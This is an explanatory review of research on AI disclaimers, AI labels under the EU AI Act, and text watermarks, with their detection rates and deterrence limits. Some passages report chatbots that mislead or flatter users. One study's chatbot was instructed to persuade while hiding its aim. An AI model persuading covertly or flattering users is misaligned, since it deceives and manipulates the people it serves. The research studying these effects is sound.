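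A disclaimer would need to achieve that result. But sources help only if people open them, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with AI search in which participants rarely clicked on the links. Chatbots can also provide sources that are inaccurate or don't support the answer.

Users may also benefit from knowing where a system tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which telling people about an AI system's typical errors, in three kinds of task, helped them detect mistakes and rely on the system more appropriately. A tax authority could warn that its chatbot often gets last year's thresholds wrong, so that people know which numbers to look up.

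Feedback on actual mistakes has an even clearer effect. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with an AI model that argued for right or wrong answers. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for a model that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the model that had always been wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time, and the always-right model did no better, at 38%.

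People can therefore learn to resist a bad adviser, but only if they find out that it was wrong. Outside the laboratory, they may find out too late or never. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice about a contract may not discover the mistake until a dispute years later, and someone who abandons a friendship after a flattering conversation may never realize it was a mistake.

Stakes also affect how much people rely on AI advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions on which the AI's advice was always wrong, and let them decline to answer. People with access to the AI almost never declined. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI, yet were nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants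 followed the AI less and answered more accurately, but still declined far less often than people without AI. Warnings may therefore have more effect when users already have something to lose, but the researchers did not test warnings.

### The case for disclaimers

The strongest practical argument for disclaimers is that they take little effort to add and little of people's time. A developer can add a line of text to every answer without retraining the model. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the disclaimer slowed people down the least of the three changes, while the implicit answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice in the estimation task. The disclaimer made the advice seem less helpful, but unlike highlighting, it did not significantly lower people's ratings of how accurate the advice was.

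Easy measures can be worthwhile even when their effects are too small for an experiment to detect. There is also some evidence that warnings help. Bo and colleagues found a benefit on the logic questions, and they cite an earlier study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on incorrect AI guidance in a classroom. In both cases, people were working through a problem and could judge some of the reasoning themselves. Reminders may help most in such situations, since they can prompt people to use knowledge they already have.

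However, a disclaimer that works also makes people spend time checking answers that were right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer in 100 is wrong and a disclaimer leads users to check an extra 2% of answers. Out of 10,000 answers, they make 200 extra checks and catch at most two errors. If each check takes five minutes, that is about eight hours of checking per error caught. That time is worthwhile for catching a dangerous dose of medicine, but not for correcting a film's release date. Showing a warning only with high-stakes answers would avoid much of the unnecessary checking, and people might take longer to start ignoring it.

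Disclaimers also tell people that a product makes mistakes, which they arguably have a right to know whether or not it changes their behaviour. A company may also hope that a disclaimer will protect it in court, but Blanchard and colleagues consider that protection limited. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

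Courts have punished lawyers for filing documents with citations that AI had invented, treating the errors as failures to check. These cases show that professional training and having a great deal to lose don't guarantee that people will check. A public database listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings of all kinds worldwide by mid-May 2026, but like other collections of incidents, it can't show how often warnings fail.

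Field studies that could settle the question are rare. Almost all the experiments described here observed people for a single session, often with questions the researchers had chosen. None shows whether someone who has used the same chatbot every day for a year still reads the warning at the bottom of the screen.

The main danger of a weak disclaimer is that it makes other measures seem unnecessary. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation posting the notice may also advertise its chatbot as reliable, which undermines the doubt the notice is meant to create. Ibrahim and colleagues fear that warnings about sycophancy may offer a false sense of protection, and recommend changing the model's behaviour. For example, a chatbot could present several perspectives on a quarrel, or ask the user questions about it before taking their side.

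## Does telling people that something is AI reduce its influence?

An AI label tells people that something is AI but, unlike a disclaimer, doesn't warn of errors. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this disclosure allows people to "calibrate their trust in the content". Organisations that use AI must also label deepfakes, and AI-generated text about matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

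The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) lists manipulation at scale among the risks these obligations should reduce. An AI label can reduce manipulation only if people don't already know the source is AI, become more critical when they find out, and then change what they believe or do.

### A chatbot that hides its aim

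Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this on 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom in the week before Article 50 took effect. The experiment had four steps:

1. Each participant rated one policy, drawn at random from 60, on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no disclosure, an AI label, or an AI label together with the chatbot's aim and instructions.
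3. Participants exchanged between two and six rounds of messages with a chatbot, which the researchers presented as outreach from a campaign for the policy. Its instructions were to win support with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.
4. Participants rated the policy again.

The chatbot had no information about who had seen which disclosure, so it could not adapt its arguments.

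| Group | What participants saw | Average rise in support |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | Only the chat window | 12.6 points |
| AI label | A card before the chat and banners during it, identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| AI label and intent | The same card with the chatbot's position, method and instructions added, and banners stating that its task was to change their opinion | 6.3 points |

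The similar results with and without the AI label could mean that the label has no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to distinguish these possibilities. Before collecting any data, they decided to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points as practically equivalent to none. The data ruled out both a reduction in persuasion of 3.7 points or more and an increase of that size.

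In a statistical model that accounts for differences between the policies, the label's estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. So the label could still have removed about two points of persuasion, or roughly a sixth of the chatbot's effect. But this result is much firmer than the one for sycophancy warnings.

The label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. In every group, including those who had seen no label, 98% to 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the people without a label remembered seeing one. Participants who were shown the label had noticed it, since 97.8% of the group that saw only the AI label recalled it.

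The experiment therefore shows that labelling an obvious chatbot makes little difference. It can't show what happens when people mistake an AI for a human and then learn the truth, because almost nobody made that mistake. A label might matter more on a social media account that passes for a person. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a study by Boissin and colleagues (2025) in which an AI was about as persuasive when people thought it was human as when they knew it was an AI.

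### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

Disclosing the chatbot's intent halved its influence. Showing people its instructions as well as the AI label reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies. People who saw the instructions were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, mentally argued against the chatbot's points more, and felt colder towards it, but they were not significantly angrier.

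The disclosure combined several pieces of information, so we can't tell which mattered. People may have reacted to the chatbot's aim, or to learning that it had been instructed to hide that aim. A campaign that argued openly would have no such instructions to disclose. Some participants may also have reported a smaller change of mind because they didn't want to seem easily influenced.

Disclosing a motive had no measurable effect in Greubel and colleagues' investment experiment. One possible reason Rauchfleisch and Jungherr got a different result is that their participants learned exactly which position the chatbot would push, and could recognise the attempt when it came. Their participants also had to complete at least two rounds of conversation, whereas people outside an experiment could read the disclosure and leave, which would make disclosure more protective than their experiment suggests.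 Disclosure could be less protective if people see it repeatedly and stop paying attention to it.

The experiment measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether they moved in the right direction, so a disclosure that reduces persuasion may not improve judgement. A public health agency that used a chatbot to explain a vaccine would presumably lose influence too. Participants who saw the intent disclosure also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. This gives campaigns a reason to avoid such disclosures or describe their aims misleadingly, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They suggest as a model the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors but do not cover chatbots.

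### Labels on written messages

A written message gives readers fewer clues to its origin than a chatbot does, so a label adds more information. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated argument for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. In the unlabelled group, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the others were unsure.

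The messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. Although 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, the label changed the message's effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). It also did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. This is better evidence against the assumption behind AI labels than the chatbot experiment, because many readers learned the source only from the label and were still about as persuaded as those who saw no label.

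The result has limits. The label described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some of the distrust that a plain label would cause. Few people had firm views on the policies, and the messages relied on evidence and logic, which readers may find convincing whoever wrote them. Older participants did respond less to messages labeled as AI-written than to those labeled as human-written.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that a label can change how people see an article without changing their view of its subject. They recruited a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which represents the public better than the volunteer panels most such studies use. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. Half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article.

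The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy differed by only 0.02 points between the two groups, which could easily be due to chance. But Wang and colleagues did not measure support before people read the article, and every group read one. If the article persuaded nobody, the note had no influence to reduce. Gallegos and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring opinions before and after.

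Earlier research may look contradictory because people's opinion of a text can differ from its effect on them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI instead of a human. But people can rate an argument poorly and still move towards its conclusion. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. But disclosure does not always change behaviour. The Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* describes a game in which strangers read a message and then decided how much real money to send each other. They sent no less when a label stated that AI had helped write the message.

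### Images, and warnings that a claim is false

Labels have a clearer effect on misleading images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from late 2023 in which 7,579 Americans saw a social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. The first experiment compared four labels with no label. An "AI-Generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for a label describing the image as manipulated and 0.23 for a "False" label that cited fact-checkers.

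The "AI-Generated" label did not significantly change people's stated willingness to share the post in either experiment. In the first, all three labels that did not mention AI reduced it. In the second, a label stating that an AI-generated image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, but all the labels had smaller effects on sharing, and many of those effects were no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

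People share posts for reasons other than believing them, such as finding them funny, and an AI label doesn't make a post less funny. But people may be embarrassed to share something that a fact-checker has marked as false. Research on fact-checkers' warnings is more encouraging than research on AI labels. Martel and Rand reviewed earlier studies and found that warnings are effective against misinformation. Wittenberg and colleagues also conclude from previous experiments that labelling content as false generally reduces both belief and sharing, even among people inclined to see the labels as biased.

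In Wittenberg and colleagues' data, the difference in belief between the "False" and "AI-Generated" labels could be due to chance. Most of the evidence on sharing comes from surveys that ask people what they would share. Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman studied warnings on Twitter and found that, overall, the warnings did not change how people interacted with posts, although those that gave context or a good explanation could reduce interaction. A fact-checker also has to establish that a claim is false, which takes longer than establishing that software made the image.

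*Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) argues that AI labels confuse how content was made with whether it is true. An AI-generated diagram can be accurate, and a genuine photograph with the wrong caption can mislead. Wittenberg and colleagues could not measure the harm from this confusion because every post they used was misleading, so any drop in belief counted as an improvement.

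### What happens to true and unlabelled posts

To test for side effects, an experiment needs true and false claims, each shown with both AI-generated and non-AI images. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States 24 posts, six of each combination, and asked whether they believed each claim. A control group saw no AI labels. Another group saw correct labels on all the AI-generated images, and in the last group, a third of the posts were wrongly labelled or wrongly left unlabelled. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the control group.

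| Post | Belief when labels were in use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | Lower | Better judgement |
| True claim, AI-generated image | Lower | Worse judgement |
| False claim, human-made image | Higher | Worse judgement |
| True claim, human-made image | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Participants seem to have treated a label as a sign that a claim was false, and the absence of one as a sign that it could be true. The labels did not make them think harder about the claims. The intended benefit was small. People correctly rejected false claims with AI-generated images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. Across all the posts, the groups with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, although that difference was only just significant.

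Researchers had already seen a similar pattern with fact-checks, called the implied truth effect. When only some false stories carry a warning, people find the others more credible, perhaps because they assume someone has checked them. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain to participants how the labelling works.

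It is unclear how far the effect extends to AI labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi, which used news headlines without images, found no such spillover. Another experiment, reported by The Debrief, found that disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. This matches Höltervennhoff and colleagues' finding on true claims but contradicts their finding on false ones. Labels seem to reduce belief in accurate AI content more consistently than they improve people's judgement.

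### Labels on real platforms

The effect on unlabelled content matters because platforms fail to label much of what AI generates. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They collected 10,722 posts on topics where EU law expects platforms to limit risks, such as elections and public health, and had experts examine 500 of them. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified, which had a median of 160,000 views. When the researchers uploaded AI-generated content that carried standard signals of its origin, the platforms labelled 61% of it.

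A rough calculation shows how labelling only some deepfakes could fail to reduce belief in deepfakes overall. Suppose 100 deepfakes get the same number of views, and a label lowers the share of viewers who believe a deepfake by 2.8 percentage points, as in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment. If platforms label 33 of them, average belief across all 100 falls by about 0.9 points. But if the labels also make viewers more likely to believe the other 67, an increase of only 1.4 points for each would cancel that reduction. The size of that increase on a real platform is unknown.

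Labels may also have less effect in a feed than in an experiment. Wittenberg and colleagues' participants looked at a single post, and some still said they had not noticed the label at first. People scrolling through a feed spend a few seconds on each post. But a feed mixes human and AI content, which may make labels matter more. In an experiment with Airbnb profiles, people had less trust in profiles attributed to AI only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing.

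Audits such as the one by Rijsbosch and colleagues measure whether labels appear, not how viewers respond to them. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with content that had an AI label. Lower engagement could limit the spread of misleading posts, but it also gives people who post AI content a reason not to disclose it. The EU's AI Act does not require private individuals to label deepfakes they post for personal reasons, so whether those deepfakes get labelled depends largely on whether platforms detect them.

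China has had compulsory labelling for longer, under national rules that took effect in September 2025. It should therefore be the best place to study effects on a whole population, but there appears to be no published estimate of how the rules changed what Chinese users believe or share. Any estimate would also have to account for the growth of AI-generated content over the same period.

### Reasons that do not depend on persuasion

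An AI label can be justified even if it has no effect on persuasion. The European Commission also bases the duty to inform people on personal autonomy and human dignity. Someone who confides in a machine, believing it to be a sympathetic stranger, has arguably been wronged, even if the advice was good and they would have followed it had they known. People may also want to avoid AI-generated content, for example to support human illustrators, and they can't do so unless they can identify it. About three quarters of the people who saw labels in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment wanted them on real platforms.

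A label meant to inform people works if they end up knowing what they are looking at. By that standard, several of these labels did well. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, most readers could not identify the author of an unlabelled message, but nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said that the "AI-Generated" label did more than the "False" label to help them understand how an image was made. A label that informs people without making them engage less may even be preferable when the content is harmless. The label on Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot added little even by this standard, because people already knew it was AI.

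But a two-word label is often poor information. Germani and Spitale give the example of an artist who uses an AI image as a first sketch and paints over it by hand. Calling the result AI-generated ignores most of the work, and leaving it unlabelled hides the AI's part. They would prefer people to explain how they used AI and what they checked. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research on news articles that disclosed in detail how journalists had used AI and who was accountable for the result. Readers checked sources more often, as supporters of labels hope, but they also reported less trust and were less willing to subscribe. A news organisation that explains its use of AI in detail may therefore lose readers to one that does not.

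## Do watermarks deter people from misusing AI output?

AI labels are for the people who see AI output. A watermark, which is a hidden signal in the output, might also deter people from misusing AI if they expect to be caught and penalised. For example, a student may write their own essay if they expect the watermark to give them away. *SoK*, a survey of watermarking research (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), includes deterring academic dishonesty among the uses of watermarks, alongside combating misinformation and fraud.

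Developers can watermark images, audio, video and text. Most of the recent argument has been about text, which is a particularly hard case because people can reword it so easily.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "grey" or "overcast". The meaning is much the same either way, so the model can use a random number to choose.

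Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which the company described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), replaces that random number with one that a detector can reconstruct later. Google has used the method in Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic now uses a version of it in Claude. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, explain the procedure:

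1. The model draws several candidates for the next token, using its normal probabilities. The same token can come up more than once.
2. A formula combines a secret key with the preceding tokens to give each candidate a score. Without the key, the scores look random.
3. The candidates go through a knockout tournament. The one with the higher score advances from each pairing, and the overall winner becomes the next token.
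4. To check a text later, a detector with the same key recomputes the score of each token and takes the average. Watermarked text tends to have a higher average than other text.

A simple version has two candidates, one round, and scores of 0 or 1. Suppose the model is equally likely to draw "grey" or "overcast", and the key gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0. The model draws "overcast" twice a quarter of the time, and then "overcast" wins. Otherwise "grey" comes up at least once and wins, so the watermark raises the chance of "grey" from 50% to 75%.

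After other preceding words, the scores might favour "overcast", or they might be equal and have no effect. Over many sentences, the model therefore uses each word about as often as it would without the watermark, but the words it chooses score 1 about 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% in text written without the key.

That difference shows up only over many words. In 200 choices like this one, unmarked text would contain an average of 100 words that score 1, and watermarked text would contain 125. A detector that flags any text with at least 117 would wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts and catch about 89% of watermarked ones. With only 20 choices, the averages are 10 and 12.5. Keeping false alarms below 1% would then require a threshold of 16, and the detector would catch only about 8% of watermarked texts. Real systems can run more rounds, which strengthens the signal, but short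 answers are still harder to detect than long ones.

Watermarks are also hard to detect in predictable text. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right word is "Mathematica", so the key can't affect the choice. If one token has a probability of 99%, the two candidates in the tiny example differ only about 2% of the time, and the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.505. A detector would need more than 600 times as many tokens to separate marked from unmarked text as clearly as before. Computer code contains many predictable tokens because changing one can break the program.

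### How often a detector finds the mark

Outsiders can't compare Anthropic's or Google's models with the watermark on and off, so Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions once with the watermark and twice without it. One unwatermarked answer used the same random starting point as the watermarked answer, and the other used a different one. Comparing the two unwatermarked answers showed how much answers differ by chance. The models also attempted 364 programming problems, ten times under each condition.

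The watermark changed the prose no more than a new starting point did. In blind comparisons, another AI model preferred the watermarked answers about half the time. The table shows the results for code and for detection, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked texts.

| Measure | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed their tests, with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs that passed their tests, without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |
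| Watermarked prose detected, 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Watermarked prose detected, 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Chance that watermarked prose outscores unmarked prose | 78% | 82% |
| Chance that watermarked code outscores unmarked code | 55% | 57% |

In the last two rows, 50% would mean that the detector is guessing, and it did little better than that on code. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. The watermark reduced Llama's share of correct programs by about three percentage points, more than chance would explain, but did not measurably reduce Gemma's. The difficulty of detecting the watermark in code seems to be a more serious problem than the damage many users had complained it would do.

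OpenAI reports better detection for its own watermark, textGrain. According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), the company's detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and in about 95% of passages twice as long, while allowing false alarms on 1% of unmarked texts. OpenAI found substantially lower rates for mathematics, where word choice is less flexible.

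These figures are not directly comparable with those of Nemecek and colleagues, who used a different watermark, smaller models and a detector that only averages the scores. But both sets of tests showed the same weaknesses, and rewriting or translating a text can remove either watermark. A long essay that a student pastes in unchanged is close to the best case for detecting a watermark. A watermark in a 30-word scam message is much harder to find, even if the scammer makes no effort to hide the message's origin.

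### From detection to deterrence

All of these tests measure detection, which is a surrogate outcome for deterrence. A detector could recognise every watermarked text in the world without deterring anyone, if nobody used it or nobody knew about it. For a watermark to deter a student from handing in a chatbot's essay, five things have to be true:

- The chatbot the student uses marks its output.
- The mark survives any editing, and a detector can find it.
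- Someone runs the essay through the detector.
- The school penalises the student when it finds the mark.
- The student knows all this before deciding whether to cheat.

The first four determine the actual risk. With invented probabilities of 50%, 80%, 10% and 50%, each applying to the essays that remain after the previous step, the risk of a penalty is:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.02

The student would face a penalty for one such essay in 50. If the essay saves ten hours of work and the penalty is retaking a course that takes 200 hours, the expected loss is four hours, so a student who cares only about time still gains by cheating.

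A perfect detector would raise the second figure from 80% to 100%, but the overall risk from 2% to only 2.5%. If the school instead checked half of all essays, the risk would rise to 10% and the expected loss to 20 hours, which is more than the student saves by using AI. Better watermarks therefore add little deterrence when hardly anyone checks for them.

Someone who hands in 20 such essays, each with an independent 2% risk of a penalty, has about a 33% chance of at least one penalty. This calculation doesn't apply to a student who always uses a chatbot without a watermark, because then the risk is zero every time. Individual risks also differ from the average because people who plan their misuse carefully are the most likely to choose an unmarked tool or rewrite the output. The watermark therefore mostly puts careless or impulsive people at risk.

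The fifth condition concerns how likely people think they are to be caught, which may differ from the actual risk. A student who has never heard of watermarks will not fear them, however good the detector is, while one who wrongly believes that every teacher has a detector may be too frightened to cheat. Announcing a watermark could therefore deter some people even if the detector works poorly, at least until they notice that nobody they know has gotten in trouble.

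### Warning students, and catching them

No published trial appears to have tested whether a watermark deters anyone. The closest evidence is a field experiment on plagiarism, *Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates* (Dench and Joyce, 2022). Dench and Joyce emailed students to tell them that their software could detect when one student had copied another's work. Each student was randomly assigned to get the email a week before one assignment or a week before the next. Only one group had been warned by the first of these assignments, so comparing the two groups on it shows the warning's effect. Students who cheated were also told that they had been caught and were on a watch list.

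The warning had little effect on cheating. The watch-list notice cut later attempts by at least 65%, though the exact figure depended on the course and on which students the analysis included. Georgia Tech quotes the researchers' conclusion that "boilerplate messaging in syllabi regarding academic integrity appears to be largely ignored".

The finding about the warning is the stronger of the two because it comes from random assignment. Every student whom the software caught received the watch-list notice, so there was no random comparison group of caught students who didn't receive it. Some of them might have cheated less on the next assignment anyway. Some may also have switched to copying from outside the class, such as by buying answers online, which the software could not detect. They would have counted as reformed. The equivalent displacement for AI would be switching to a chatbot without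 a watermark.

The researchers also could not confirm that students had read the warning. This hardly matters to a company deciding how much to expect from a watermark, since many people won't read its announcement either. It matters more to a teacher, who could explain the detector in class and might get a better result than the email did.

Detection had several advantages in the trial that AI watermarks lack. The teachers could check every assignment, knew who had submitted it, and could penalise students in the same course. Someone who posts AI-generated propaganda under a false name faces none of this. The evidence was also stronger, because two near-identical assignments are hard to explain innocently, whereas a watermark shows only that an AI system was involved. If a warning had little effect under those conditions, a general announcement that a chatbot's text carries a hidden mark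 will probably have little effect on students either.

The watch-list result is more encouraging for schools. Getting caught convinced people that they could be detected, which the warning had not done. A school with access to a detector could try the same approach by telling a student that it had found a watermark and would check their future work. But this can only work after the first offence, and only if the school checks for watermarks.

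Some students break the rules because they don't understand them. Campus Technology's *Plagiarism Deterred Through Information, Not Threats* (2010) describes a field experiment in which a 15-minute online tutorial on what plagiarism is and how to avoid it reduced cases by up to 65%. Rules on AI are newer and vary more between teachers than rules on copying, so students are probably often confused about them, and a watermark doesn't clear up that confusion.

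### Why OpenAI held its watermark back

OpenAI had a text watermark for years before it released one. In a survey the company commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained and Willison (2024) quotes. But in a survey of ChatGPT users the same month, 69% thought that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival did not.

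OpenAI's watermark was ready in 2024, and a source at the company said releasing it would be as easy as pressing a button. Laptop Mag's *OpenAI has anti-cheating technology ready to launch, so why won't it?* reports that OpenAI feared losing users and was concerned about unfair effects on non-native English speakers. The company said it was still considering the method while it researched alternatives.

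The 30% figure suggests that many users would care about a watermark, which deterrence requires. But it measures what people said they would do, and honest users may have been as worried as dishonest ones. The survey question also involved a rival with no watermark. People could switch to that rival, so the survey doesn't measure how many would have given up a dishonest use altogether. Willison, a software developer, concluded that a watermark on one product among many would be ineffective and a competitive disadvantage.

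In *AI Watermarking*, a study of proposed watermarking laws, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) expect companies to give watermarking low priority without outside pressure, because marking AI output may discourage people from using AI tools.

### The law and the first large rollouts

That pressure came from the European Union. Article 50 of its AI Act, which also covers visible labels, requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a later amendment gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems already on the market, and until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detection work across different companies' systems. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI,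 have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply.

Anthropic announced its watermark in August and applied it worldwide because the company had no reliable way to limit it to Europe. Users cannot switch it off. By early December it covered Anthropic's current models and many older ones, although it may be unreliable on some older models when a programmer changes certain settings.

Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) reports that dozens of people wrote on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions over the watermark, and that Business Insider spoke to four of them. Anthropic said it had seen no overall increase in cancellations. Nemecek and colleagues add that a tool on the programming site GitHub, advertised as a way to remove the watermark, received more than 10,000 endorsements within a week, although nobody had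 published evidence that it worked.

These reactions show that some users knew and cared about the watermark, but they are poor evidence that it deters misuse. The customers who spoke to journalists used Claude for work such as coding, editing and translation, and some feared trouble with clients or employers who restrict AI. A translator who leaves for that reason may have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's statement is inconclusive too, because total cancellations could stay level even if a few hundred worried people left. Free users have no subscription to cancel, and subscribers can still use a different chatbot for dishonest tasks.

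ChatGPT, which still had no text watermark, was an obvious alternative at the time. MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* cites a survey from the second quarter of 2026 in which half of consumers used it. In October, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) that it would comply with the European rules. It planned to watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex by default in the EU, but not elsewhere. Businesses that build on its models can switch the watermark on in any country.

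A student in London or New York can therefore still get unmarked text from the most popular chatbot. People can also avoid watermarks by using open-weight models, since whoever runs the model controls how it picks words and can leave the watermark out. A law that covers every company in a market reduces the commercial penalty that worried OpenAI, but it can't remove these alternatives.

### Who can check, and what happens next

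Teachers, editors and employers can act on a text watermark only if they have access to a detector. In August, Anthropic said it would soon offer one. In early December, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* still described text detection as a private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups can apply for access, as can some businesses that have to check their own output.

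Anthropic has a free public checker, but *Check if a file was made with Claude* explains that the tool does not check text. It reads a signed note attached to files such as images, and taking a screenshot can remove that note. OpenAI launched its text detector only for approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

Keeping a detector private helps prevent someone who wants to hide a text's origin from editing and rechecking it until the watermark is gone. But restricting access also lowers the chance that anyone checks, which had the most room to improve in the calculation above. A university can apply to Anthropic for access, but a private tutor, a small magazine or a customer who suspects a fake review mostly cannot.

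Someone who finds a watermark may have no rule to enforce. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that laws generally do not require people to disclose every use of AI. The EU's labelling duty does not cover most AI-generated text. Schools and employers can set stricter rules, but the penalty depends on those rules and not on the watermark.

The mark also does not identify the user. Anthropic says that its watermark contains nothing that could lead back to a person, organisation or conversation. This doesn't matter when a student's name is on the essay, but an anonymous fraudster has little to fear. Other designs can carry a short message, such as an account number. Nemecek and colleagues note that a company could also identify customers by giving each a different key, and that outsiders could not tell from the text whether it had done so. Either approach would make misuse easier to penalise,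 but would also make ordinary users' writing traceable.

Google has watermarked Gemini's text for about two years, so any effect on misuse could in principle be visible by now. Google's published results concern the quality of the text. In a comparison of nearly 20 million responses, users gave similar ratings to watermarked and unwatermarked text. There appear to be no comparable figures on whether students, fraudsters or propagandists used Gemini less after the watermark was introduced.

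### Uses that do not depend on fear

A watermark can be useful without changing the behaviour of the person who generated the text. Developers train new models on text from the internet, which contains more and more AI output. Zhao and colleagues describe the danger of "model collapse", in which models get worse as each generation learns from the output of earlier ones. A developer can use its own watermark to detect much of that text and leave it out of the training data. It already has the key needed for detection and doesn't need to punish anyone. Missing some of the text does little damage as long as the developer catches most of it.

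Even when a watermark fails to deter misuse, it can help investigators trace false stories or recognise that many different scam messages came from the same AI model. It might also help settle disputes about whether a model produced a harmful text attributed to it, although a missing mark would not prove that it didn't. Watermarks may even work better for these purposes if the people who produce the text don't know about them, because they won't try to remove them.

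Watermarks are more reliable than software that uses a text's style to estimate whether AI wrote it. Such software relies on differences between human and machine writing, which shrink as models improve. OpenAI withdrew its own such tool in 2023 because of its low accuracy. A watermark detector uses a key to look for a specific signal, so its operator can estimate in advance how often unmarked text will trigger it by chance.

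### The risk of accusing the innocent

A low rate of false alarms can still produce many false accusations. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays of about 150 words, 1,000 of them from a watermarked chatbot. At the detection rates OpenAI reported, the detector would correctly flag 800 and wrongly flag 90 of the other 9,000, so about one flagged student in ten would be innocent. If only 100 essays came from the chatbot, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 99, so most flagged students would be innocent. A stricter threshold would protect more innocent students but miss more chatbot essays. Longer essays would ease the problem.

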